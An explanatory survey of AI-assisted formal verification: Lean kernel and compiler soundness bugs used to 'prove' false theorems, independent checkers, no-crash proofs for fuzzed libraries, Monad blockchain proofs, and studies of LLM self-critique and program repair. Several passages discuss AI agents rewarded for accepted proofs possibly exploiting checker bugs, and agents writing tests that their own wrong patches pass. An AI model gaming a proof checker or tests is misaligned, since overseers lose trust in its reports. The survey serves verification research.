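The proof checker, Lean's kernel, is the part of the trusted base that all Lean proofs share. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. It contained no "sorry" or other placeholder, and the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof was invalid and relied on a bug in the kernel.

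In Lean, people define a type of data by listing the ways to build its values. A tree, for example, might consist of a number and a list of smaller trees. The new type, tree, appears inside another type, list, and the kernel handles this by generating an auxiliary type. The bug arose when the outer type had a parameter that none of its fields used. This parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. Someone could put a badly formed expression there and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including that the Collatz conjecture is false.

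An ordinary proof couldn't trigger the bug, because other parts of Lean catch the bad expression before it gets to the kernel. But a Lean file can also contain programs that build proofs and send them straight to the kernel. The bug therefore matters mainly to people who check proofs from sources they don't trust, such as an AI agent that gets a reward for every accepted proof.

Two common precautions failed to catch the bug. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, the false proof depended on no axioms, so listing its axioms revealed no problem. The release notes from Lean (2026) report that the bug also got past comparator, a tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted copy of the theorem's statement.

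On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean team had a fix within an hour and released version 4.32.2 the same day. The kernel now checks the expressions it used to skip.

### Why a second checker helps, and when it doesn't

A Lean proof is a file that any compatible checker can examine, so a user doesn't have to rely on one kernel. The best-known alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, so it is unlikely to share a mistake with Lean's own kernel.

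Yet the Collatz disproof also passed nanoda. The version Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, for which a fix already existed. The proof contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, placed where the official kernel never inspected it. Two checkers with different bugs protect well against accidents, but less well against someone who can study both and build a proof that exploits the bugs in each.

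On July 30, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares storing whole proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later, de Moura reported several more kernel bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. Nanoda caught all of them. People had gone looking for these bugs, so they don't quite answer Paulson's point, but they show that a second checker can reject what the first accepts.

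The other checker has to be independent. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied the design of that part. Mario Carneiro is working on a proof that lean4lean follows Lean's logic, but the proof didn't yet cover this kind of type. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug. As with lean-zip's archive parser, the error was in a part that nobody had proved correct.

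Paulson would prefer smaller kernels. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few basic axioms and derive complicated data types from them, so a mistake in the derivation can't produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel has such types built in. Paulson says that deriving these types takes much more work.

Lean's developers have mostly chosen to prove their checkers correct. Under Joachim Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel called con-leche and a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof still assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent, and that Lean's compiler and runtime work, because con-leche is itself a Lean program. The official kernel also checked the proof, which is a little circular. But a mistake in the proof would have gone unnoticed only if it happened to hit a kernel bug, which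 is much less likely than someone exploiting a bug deliberately.

To guard against errors in the compiler and runtime, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking method. Since October, a single command has been able to check a project with the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command also runs a copy of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, instead of continuing with a wrong answer.

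The extra checking can be fast. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But de Moura says the current method won't scale to the largest AI-written projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has seen no agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. He considers the risk of unprompted cheating theoretical so far, though AI has made such bugs much easier to find.

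### When compiled code and its definition disagree

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a different kind of flaw, in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. Every Lean function has a logical definition, which proofs use, and a compiled version, which runs. If someone asked this function for one byte at a very high position, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

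Lean has a proof method called `native_decide` that runs compiled code and accepts the result as true. Trail of Bits used it to prove that the piece was the whole text, then used ordinary evaluation to prove that the same piece was empty. From this contradiction they "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

Anyone who uses `native_decide` agrees to trust the compiler, so the kernel wasn't at fault. Lean records this trust as an extra axiom, so here a list of axioms does reveal the problem. The flaw affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The Lean team fixed a related memory error within about three hours of the report and the disagreement within five days.

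Trail of Bits doesn't discuss what the flaw means for programs like lean-zip. A theorem about a program that calls this function could be proved without `native_decide`. The theorem would be true and its list of axioms clean, but the compiled program could still behave differently from what the theorem states.

### Reading a claim that something was "checked in Lean"

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) offers four questions for judging such claims, particularly when AI wrote the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* puts them roughly as follows:

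1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

The first question can be the hardest to answer. Someone stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean might naturally write that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0^*n* + 0^*n* = 0^*n*. An expert would notice this mistake at once, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions, where mistakes are harder to spot. OpenAI released about 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October, and Xena Project found around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never said that it did.

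Compiling can also be an obstacle. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The Xena Project's reviewer ran out of memory trying to compile it, so Anthropic had to lend them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Artificial Wasteland applied the questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own web pages. Six kernels accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in the others now depended on one more standard axiom than the pages stated. The most common fault was in the pages' wording, where thirteen statements claimed more than the files proved.

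The same thing can easily happen with software. "Lean-zip is proved correct" claims more than "decompression reverses compression", and a model-written specification can make the difference even larger. But the four questions are designed for mathematics, where nobody needs to run the theorem. Lean-zip's main theorem could pass all four, and the program would still have crashed on a 156-byte file. For software, we also need to ask which parts of the program have theorems and what happens between the proved source code and the running program. De Moura's team wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler. Another option is to prove properties of the compiled code directly.

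## Proofs for 123 open-source libraries: the Anthropic and Theorem project

A proof about compiled code doesn't depend on the compiler, but it sounds like even more work than a proof about source code, and those already took a great deal of work. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, which Kleppmann calculates as half a person-day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At that rate, a 10,000-line library would keep one person busy for more than twenty years. The proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

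Kleppmann argues that so few projects wrote such proofs because, for most software, the bugs cost less than a proof would, and users bear much of that cost anyway. Kleppmann also guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write these proofs.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem presented proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the proofs and that the work took a few weeks. Most of the proofs show only that a program doesn't crash, while the proof of seL4 shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires.

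### From a fuzzing harness to a theorem

All 123 libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each library needs at least one harness that passes a string of bytes to some part of the library. For example, a harness for a library that reads XML files might create a parser, give it the bytes as if they were a file, and then delete the parser.

The project turned these harnesses into theorems:

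1. A compiler turned the harness and the library into a single program for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions.
2. The team's tools automatically converted the expected outcome of the fuzz test into a formal statement about this program. The statement is that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean and formerly called Coq. Rocq's kernel checked the proof.
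4. If a proof failed because the program had a bug, Claude patched the bug and continued with the repaired program.

The team proved no-crash theorems for 239 harnesses, or entry points, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports. Each theorem covers far more inputs than any fuzzer could try. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, while the fuzzers run on lean-zip tried about 106 million inputs, a number with nine digits. Taken literally, "exits normally" also rules out running forever.

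An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if a condition is false. Some harnesses could therefore give stronger theorems than others, depending on what they assert. If a harness compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that it matches the original, the theorem shows that this round trip works for every input under the limit. The theorem doesn't show whether the library's output is right if the harness ignores that output.

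### What a no-crash proof needs to know

The function that returns the largest element of a list shows why these theorems are relatively easy to prove. The full proof needed an invariant with three parts, but proving that the function never reads outside the list requires only the first, that the position *i* is always between 1 and *n*. When the loop continues, *i* is less than *n*, so after the program adds 1 there is still an element at position *i*. The proof doesn't involve the provisional result, so whoever writes it doesn't have to know that the function should find the largest element.

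For the same reason, the proof also works for both faulty versions of the function. The version that stops one element early and the one that starts at 0 return wrong results, but they only read elements that exist.

The proof fails for the empty list, which has no first element to read. The earlier proof excluded this case with a precondition. A harness passes on whatever bytes it gets unless it checks them first, so someone would have to add a check for empty lists to the function or the harness.

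A proof about machine code has to deal with much more detail, because the compiled function has only processor registers and memory addresses in place of the list and the variable *i*. The proof has to establish which register holds the position at each moment and that every address the program reads is valid. The proofs have about 180 million lines in total, 900 times as many as seL4's. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a figure of about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. People don't need to read these lines, because the kernel checks them. As Kleppmann points out, it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, since the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

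### Bugs that the fuzzers had missed

While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. Some were logic errors. Others could make a program write past the end of a buffer, including one in the XML library libexpat that received the vulnerability number CVE-2026-56132. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

It makes sense that proofs would find bugs in libraries that had already been fuzzed heavily. If a bug affects one input in 2^64, random tests will almost certainly miss it. A proof has to cover every input, so it can't be completed until someone deals with the bug.

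The fuzzing harnesses also made failed proofs easier to interpret. Autoharness, the tool for Rust, calls individual functions with arbitrary values, including some that the rest of the library would never pass. A fuzzing harness instead starts with bytes that an outsider could send, so an input that crashes it is usually a real problem, unless the harness misuses the library.

When Claude patched a library, the proof applies to the patched version. Users are protected only after the library's maintainers accept the patch and the users install the new version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the formal statements for programs that Claude couldn't prove safe. The figure of 239 therefore counts only successful attempts.

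### Why each proof needed so little human work

People had already written the harnesses for fuzzing. They had worked out which functions receive untrusted data, in what order to call them and how to set them up. This takes some knowledge of each library, which Anthropic and Theorem didn't have to acquire themselves because they reused the harnesses.

The rest of the specification was almost the same for every program. "Does not crash" means the same for an XML parser as for an image decoder, so nobody had to write a postcondition for each program. The team also needed only one formal model of the processor and one of the operating system for all 239 entry points.

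Anthropic's page names fifteen people. If all of them worked on the project full-time for four weeks, the labour would total 60 person-weeks, or about one and a quarter person-days per entry point. This rough estimate leaves out the cost of running Claude and any earlier work on the tools, and Theorem may have contributed more people. Even if the true figure is several times higher, it is much less than the 20 person-years spent on seL4, although seL4's proof established much more.

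A library without a harness would need one written first. A language model could probably do this, but someone would have to check that the harness really uses the library. A harness that returns immediately without calling any library function never crashes, so the theorem would be true but would show nothing about the library. A precondition that no input can satisfy causes the same problem.

### Proofs that needed their own specification

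Many serious bugs don't cause crashes. A program might grant access to the wrong user or return someone else's data and then exit normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these errors logic bugs, because the software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. To prove that a program has none, someone has to make the rules explicit.

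For some programs, a published standard already specifies much of what the code must do. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows RFC 1950, the standard for the zlib format. RFC 1950 requires, for example, that the first two bytes, read as a single number, be a multiple of 31, and that the file end with an Adler-32 checksum of the original data. Someone has to translate such rules, along with the separate standard for DEFLATE, into formal definitions before a proof can start.

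A proof of this kind can rule out a wrong table of codes shared by the compressor and the decompressor, an error that lean-zip's round-trip theorem allows. But the formal version of the standard could contain the same wrong table, so someone has to compare it with the published text.

Python is harder because the whole language has no equally precise standard. In practice, the standard is the behaviour of CPython, the usual Python interpreter. For another part of the project, Claude wrote a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof in Verus that it follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs and differed for roughly 850. OpenNET reports that these were known special cases.

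These tests were useful even though the new interpreter has a proof. If the proof is valid, the interpreter follows its formal specification, so any difference from CPython must come from the specification or from an assumption behind the proof. The tests therefore mainly checked the specification. They couldn't show that it is right for every program, but they would have exposed any common mistake.

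Security protocols can require much longer specifications. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind project on libsignal, the code that the messaging app Signal uses for encryption. They proved properties including forward secrecy (someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (the conversation becomes secure again some time after such a theft). A typical fuzzing harness couldn't have supplied these properties, because a program can leak a secret without crashing.

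An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents wrote the proofs. Lean's kernel checked about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 unproved lines, which contain the specifications and a model of the processor. People have to review these lines to know what the proofs mean. They are 0.4% as long as the proofs, but three times as long as seL4's C code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs concern a test program for conversations between two people, so they don't cover all of libsignal.

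### What the no-crash theorems leave out

The theorems for the 123 libraries apply only under certain conditions:

- They cover the code that a harness reaches. If a harness calls a library with its default settings, the theorem doesn't show that other settings are safe.
- The program has a single thread. Many servers run several threads at once, and these can interfere with each other.
- The program is one self-contained file. Most programs load some of their libraries when they start, and the theorems don't cover this.
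- The program has a fixed amount of memory.
- Linux and the processor behave as their formal models say. Real hardware sometimes malfunctions.
- The processor is a RISC-V chip, whereas most phones, laptops and servers use other types.

The restriction to one processor type weakens a major advantage of the method. A proof about compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but only for that particular compiled program. Someone who compiles the same library for an ordinary laptop gets different machine code, which the theorem doesn't cover. That user has to trust the compiler and assume that the source code has no bug that appears only on the laptop's processor.

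Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, accepts that working on compiled code reduces what users have to trust, but argues that what remains is "huge". It includes the models of the processor and of a Linux process, and a mistake in either can make a theorem worthless because the theorem covers every input. A bug report, by contrast, is easy to check because anyone can run the program on the failing input.

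Keles also points out that people trusted seL4 and CompCert partly because other researchers had spent years reviewing and building on them. Even so, people found bugs in both. Keles estimates that AI has increased the amount of supposedly verified software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can handle. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" without saying which properties they proved.

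This criticism applies less to the 239 no-crash theorems than it would to theorems about 239 unrelated projects, because these theorems share their models. One careful review of the RISC-V model helps all of them, though a mistake in it could undermine them all. Reviewers can test the model by running the same instructions on it and on a real chip and comparing the results. Anthropic has invited outsiders to check the work and is releasing trusted components that weren't public before. Most reviewers will have to be specialists, since the maintainer of an XML library may never have seen a formal model of a processor.

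### Category Labs' proofs about the Monad blockchain

Category Labs, which develops software for the blockchain Monad, reports on a project at the other extreme, in which people had to use detailed knowledge of a single system to work out what to prove. The report is the company's own account and includes an advertisement for jobs in formal verification.

Monad is a blockchain, a shared record of payments and other transactions kept by many computers. To save time, the computers agree on the order of transactions before executing them. When they accept a transaction from Alice, they can check only the balance she had three blocks (batches of transactions) earlier. By the time they execute it, she may have spent the money and be unable to pay the fee, which would stop the whole blockchain.

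To prevent this, Monad reserves 10 units of its currency, MON, in each account for fees. With some exceptions, the software cancels any transaction that would use the reserve for something else. The main property Category Labs proved is that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when its turn comes. The proof, in Rocq, took four person-weeks in July 2025, when models helped little with such work. The company thinks it would now take less than one person-week.

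The proof work exposed a bug in the design before anyone had written the program. The design checked only the account that sent a transaction. But Monad lets users attach a program to their account, and other people can call it. Bob could send a transaction that called Alice's program and made it give away all her money. The check would pass because it covered only Bob's account, and Alice couldn't pay the fee for her next transaction. In June 2026, Category Labs asked Claude Opus 4.8 to review the original design document. Claude missed this bug but found another real one that people had already discovered.

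A second bug concerned a planned feature for changing the size of the reserve. Category Labs tried several models on it, some with a formal proof and some without:

| Model | Reviewed the design only | Worked with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | not tried | found the bug |
| GPT-5.4 | found the bug | not tried |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | missed it | found the bug |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | missed it | found the bug |
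| Claude Opus 4.8 | found the bug | not tried |

Proofs seem to have helped the two models tested with both methods, but these are single trials on one bug. GPT-5.2 also needed a direct request for a counterexample. The newer version of Claude may have found the bug by itself because it's a better model, or because discussions of the proof were in its training data, as Category Labs acknowledges.

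### A correct design with a faulty program

A proof about a simplified model of the rules took four person-weeks, but the real program had a bug that the model didn't. Monad executes transactions in parallel, based on provisional account balances. If an earlier transaction changes a balance that a later one relied on, the software may have to run the later one again. A new feature had changed how programmers had to record that they relied on a balance, and the code for the reserve check didn't follow the new rule, so the check could use an outdated balance. The bug crashed one computer on Monad's test network, but the company fixed it long before the public launch.

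A no-crash theorem like those for the 123 libraries wouldn't have ruled out this bug, even though it caused a crash. The bug appeared only when parallel transactions ran in a particular order, and those theorems assume a single thread.

Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find the bug when it reviewed the code together with the design document. Category Labs then gave it a formal specification of the faulty function and asked it to sketch a proof. Claude's proof was wrong, but when asked in the same conversation to look for a counterexample, it found the bug.

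The company concludes that a formal specification lets people ask models a more precise question. It may, but the trial changed two things at once, because Claude got both a specification and a request for a counterexample. The report doesn't mention a trial in which Claude had to find a counterexample to the same property stated in plain English. The company also selected bugs that its proofs had found or would have found, so the trials can't show how often a review finds bugs that a proof misses. In one of the later trials, Claude found a bug in a function that nobody had proved correct.

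Looking for counterexamples first can also save time. Proofs by Codex or Claude often take days, and if the property is false, an agent may spend all that time trying to prove it when it could have found a counterexample almost at once. Category Labs therefore writes the specification, asks for counterexamples, fixes the design and asks again before starting a proof.

The company later proved that the C++ function for the reserve check matches the model. The corresponding check in Rust, which decides which transactions to accept, still has no proof. The proof about the model also assumes seven facts about how Monad executes transactions.

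The main property leaves out some things that users care about. A blockchain that accepted no transactions would satisfy it, because there would be no accepted transaction that couldn't pay its fee. The company found that its software was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. It has since written down a property that would have ruled this out: the software cancels a transaction only if that transaction could otherwise leave a later one unable to pay.

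### Source code or compiled code

A proof about source code can find bugs that a proof about compiled code might miss, as another of Category Labs' bugs shows. A function read two neighbouring 32-byte blocks of data using a pointer to the first. The C++ standard doesn't allow a program to go from one array to the next in this way, even when they are side by side in memory. Doing so is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may assume that it never happens. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the problem even when asked to look for undefined behaviour.

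To show why this matters, Category Labs wrote a small function that stores 123 in the second of two arrays, then writes past the end of the first, replacing the 123 with 0. When compiled with GCC, a widely used compiler, the function returned 123 even though the memory contained 0. GCC had assumed that writing to the first array couldn't change the second.

A proof about compiled code checks only the code that one compiler produced. If the source code contains a bug but the compiled code is harmless, the proof can succeed, and the bug can still cause harm when a different compiler or a new version of the same one is used. A proof about the source code covers any compiler that follows the C++ standard, but it depends on the compiler having no bugs.

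Both kinds of proof also go out of date when the program changes. Category Labs proved an earlier version of the code that executes blocks in parallel, after simplifying how it handles memory. That proof doesn't cover changes made since February 2025, and the company is still adapting it to the current code.

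## A model criticising its own answers: planning, puzzles and program repair

Tests and proofs both take preparation. A developer can avoid it by asking the model that wrote an answer whether the answer is right. In a self-critique loop, the model goes through three steps:

1. It answers the question.
2. In a separate request, it gets the question and its own answer, judges whether the answer is correct, and describes any mistakes.
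3. If it judged the answer wrong, it tries again with its earlier answers and criticisms in view.

The loop ends when the model accepts an answer or runs out of rounds. In another version, an outside verifier such as a test suite checks the answers, and the model only writes them.

To measure whether self-critique works, researchers need problems whose answers a program can reliably check. Much of the early evidence therefore comes from puzzles and planning.

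### GPT-4 on puzzles and plans

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tried both versions of the loop on GPT-4, one of the strongest models of its time. They used 100 problems from each of these sets:

- Game of 24: combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one answer is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6.
- Graph colouring: give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points have the same colour.
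- Blocksworld: plan the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. Each move has preconditions, for example that nothing is on top of the block.
- Mystery Blocksworld: the same planning problem, but with misleading names for the moves and conditions.

Sound verifiers for these problems are easy to write or find. A mathematics library evaluates the arithmetic, a short loop compares the colours at both ends of every connection, and the plan validator VAL checks a plan move by move.

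GPT-4 has three roles in the self-critique loop: it guesses answers, gives verdicts and writes criticisms. To separate these roles, Stechly and colleagues let a sound verifier give the verdicts and criticisms, then made the criticisms less and less detailed. In the most extreme version, GPT-4 got the original question again and again, with no mention of its earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer. These are the percentages of problems solved:

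| | One answer | Self-critique | Sound verifier: verdict only | Sound verifier: verdict and first error | Sound verifier: 15 fresh guesses | Sound verifier: 25 fresh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique lowered the score everywhere except in Blocksworld, while a sound verifier raised it everywhere.

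Stechly and colleagues conclude that fresh guesses gave most of the benefit of detailed feedback. Fresh guesses also used fewer tokens, because the prompt didn't grow with every failed attempt. The conclusion fits three of the four rows, but detailed feedback seems to have helped a lot in Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved 87% of those problems when the verifier identified the first error, 60% when it reported only whether the answer was correct, and 72% with 25 fresh guesses.

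Guessing again from scratch works this well only if the verifier is sound. Stroebl and colleagues found that when HumanEval's weak tests are the verifier, later attempts increasingly produce wrong programs that pass.

### The verifying model's mistakes

Stechly and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4's verdicts were wrong:

| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
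| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 (6.5%) | 113 of 118 (95.8%) |
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (18.6%) | 24 of 155 (15.5%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97.1%) |

The false rejections explain the fall in graph colouring from 16% to 2%. GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring it found and kept revising until it ran out of rounds, usually ending with a worse answer. Its verdicts on colourings were right 72.4% of the time, less than the 76.4% a verifier would have achieved by rejecting everything.

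The criticisms were unreliable too. Some of GPT-4's criticisms were about connections that weren't in the network or preconditions that the plan had in fact met. In Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equals 24 but still marked the answer wrong.

The Blocksworld figures come from an earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023). In it, GPT-4 solved 40% of 100 problems alone, 55% with self-critique and 88% with feedback from VAL. Stechly and colleagues built on this work, so the two studies are not independent confirmation of each other.

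In the 2023 study, GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans that came out of the self-critique loop, or 84%. This rate isn't comparable with the 18.6% in the table above, because the loop stops as soon as GPT-4 accepts a plan, so most of the plans that come out of it are ones GPT-4 has accepted. The share of accepted plans that were valid, 54 of 92 (59%), is more informative.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

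Many people expected self-critique to work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. To colour a large network so that no two connected points share a colour, a program may have to try a huge number of combinations, but it can check a colouring by looking at each connection once. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. They reasoned that if a model can solve some of these problems, it should be even better at checking solutions.

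Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, replies that the argument compares the number of steps a program needs to find a solution with the number it needs to check one. A language model that produces likely-looking text may not be carrying out either procedure, in which case it gains nothing from one being shorter than the other.

Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with the moves renamed, supports this view. The new names make no difference to VAL, but GPT-4's score fell from 40% to 4%, and it rejected almost every correct plan. GPT-4 seems to have relied on familiar words more than on the rules.

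This leaves open whether a model can carry out a checking procedure when told to. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind, using models from October 2024, in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. Their prompt stated the rules of the domain and told the model to go through the plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and working out the resulting state.

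With this prompt, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 85.5%. When the model criticised each plan five times and used the majority verdict, the score rose to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with VAL as the verifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5% without voting.

Bohnet and colleagues also took parts out of the prompt, using puzzles with up to seven blocks. Before any criticism, Gemini solved about 56% of these. After ten rounds, it solved:

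- 79.5% with the full instructions;
- 74.4% without the rules of the domain;
- 64.0% without the three-step instructions;
- 57.5% without the request to verify each action.

So nearly all of the benefit depended on making the model carry out the check step by step. Kambhampati's distinction between running a procedure and producing plausible text seems right, but some models of late 2024 could run a procedure if the prompt spelled it out. They still made mistakes, mostly by accepting wrong answers. On a test set of these larger puzzles, the score was 79.5% with self-critique and 92.7% with VAL. The much smaller Gemma 2 didn't improve on Blocksworld.

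Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have made the old planning scores obsolete. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 solved 97.8% of the original problems in PlanBench, the collection that supplied the Blocksworld puzzles. o1 still made mistakes on harder problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that a cheaper model with an outside verifier could sometimes match or beat it. On one set, GPT-4o-mini with a verifier solved 97% of the problems within 50 attempts each, for $2.48.

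### Repairing programs after a failed test

Research on code began with a loop in which unit tests, rather than the model, decided whether a program was right. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had the model explain why its program had failed and then fix it. They compared this with using the same number of attempts to write new programs.

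The gains from repair were small and depended on the split between first drafts and repairs. On APPS, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 did best with many first drafts and few repairs. Ten drafts with one repair each had a success rate 5% higher, in relative terms, than 20 fresh programs. Two drafts with ten repairs each had a rate 3% lower than 22 fresh programs.

GPT-4's poor explanations limited how well it repaired programs. The researchers read 80 of its explanations and found 32 obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 by human programmers. When GPT-4 worked from the human explanations, the share of its repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

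Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, repeated the comparison on small models and added a kind of placebo, a message that said only that the program was wrong. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first attempt and 68.8% with up to eight repairs based on the test output. It solved the same share with the placebo, and 74.9% when it started afresh each time.

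Verma thinks repairing did worse than starting afresh because the models stuck too closely to their failed programs. Across the three Qwen models in the study, 33% to 68% of the repairs were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of the fresh programs. The gap shrank as the models' first attempts got better, and for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the two methods did about equally well.

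*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports a more positive result, that models from 2024 and 2025 benefit from self-repair without special training, even at 8 billion parameters. Any such benefit has to be compared with the gain from the same number of fresh attempts, because without that comparison Verma's smallest Qwen model would also count as a success.

### Current models reviewing their own code

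In Xiang, Zhang and colleagues' *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), models reviewed their own solutions to 116 recent contest problems of medium or high difficulty without running the code. Each model received its solution in a new request and had to return either the same program or a corrected one.

| | First draft | After self-review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
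| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5's gain can't come just from having another try, because nobody told the model which drafts had failed, and a fresh set of drafts would have scored about 71.6% again. The gain may come partly from extra thinking time, since GPT-5.5 spent an average of 39 seconds on a draft and Claude spent 86. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude may already have done most of its checking before it answered. Some fixes may also have been trivial, because at least one of GPT-5.5's drafts failed only because of formatting marks around the program.

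A coding agent can run tests as well as read its code. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much running code helps. They gave 200 SWE-bench tasks to Claude Code and Codex, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents attempted the tasks once with freedom to run code and once with instructions not to run the project's tests or scripts. On average, their solve rate was only 1.25 percentage points lower with those instructions.

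With 100 tasks in each comparison, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. When the researchers blocked Claude Code from running tests, instead of just telling it not to, the gap was four points. Memorised fixes may also have helped the agents do without tests. Lin and colleagues argue against this by pointing to an open model whose training ended before SWE-bench Verified came out, but the fixes had been public for much longer.

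More importantly, in 81% to 100% of the tasks that the agents failed, the patch had passed the checks the agent chose to run. A few of these patches may have been correct, since SWE-bench's tests have faults, but most were probably wrong. If an agent misunderstands an issue, it can write both a wrong patch and a test that the patch passes.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, tried to prevent this by splitting the work. One agent writes a test from the issue and the old code, without seeing the patch. The test has to fail on the old code. Another agent then writes the patch and can revise it up to five times if the test fails, but can't change the test. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

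| Source of the added tests | GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | Qwen 3.5 35B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 61.6 | 61.2 |
| The same model | 85.7 | 62.3 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | – | – | 65.3 |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | 89.7 | 73.4 | 69.4 |

Qwen's own tests made its patches worse. A good test fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix, but only 22.2% of Qwen's tests did so, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6's. After Tao and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen to write tests, 62.2% of the copy's tests met this standard, and using them raised the original Qwen's score to 64.1%.

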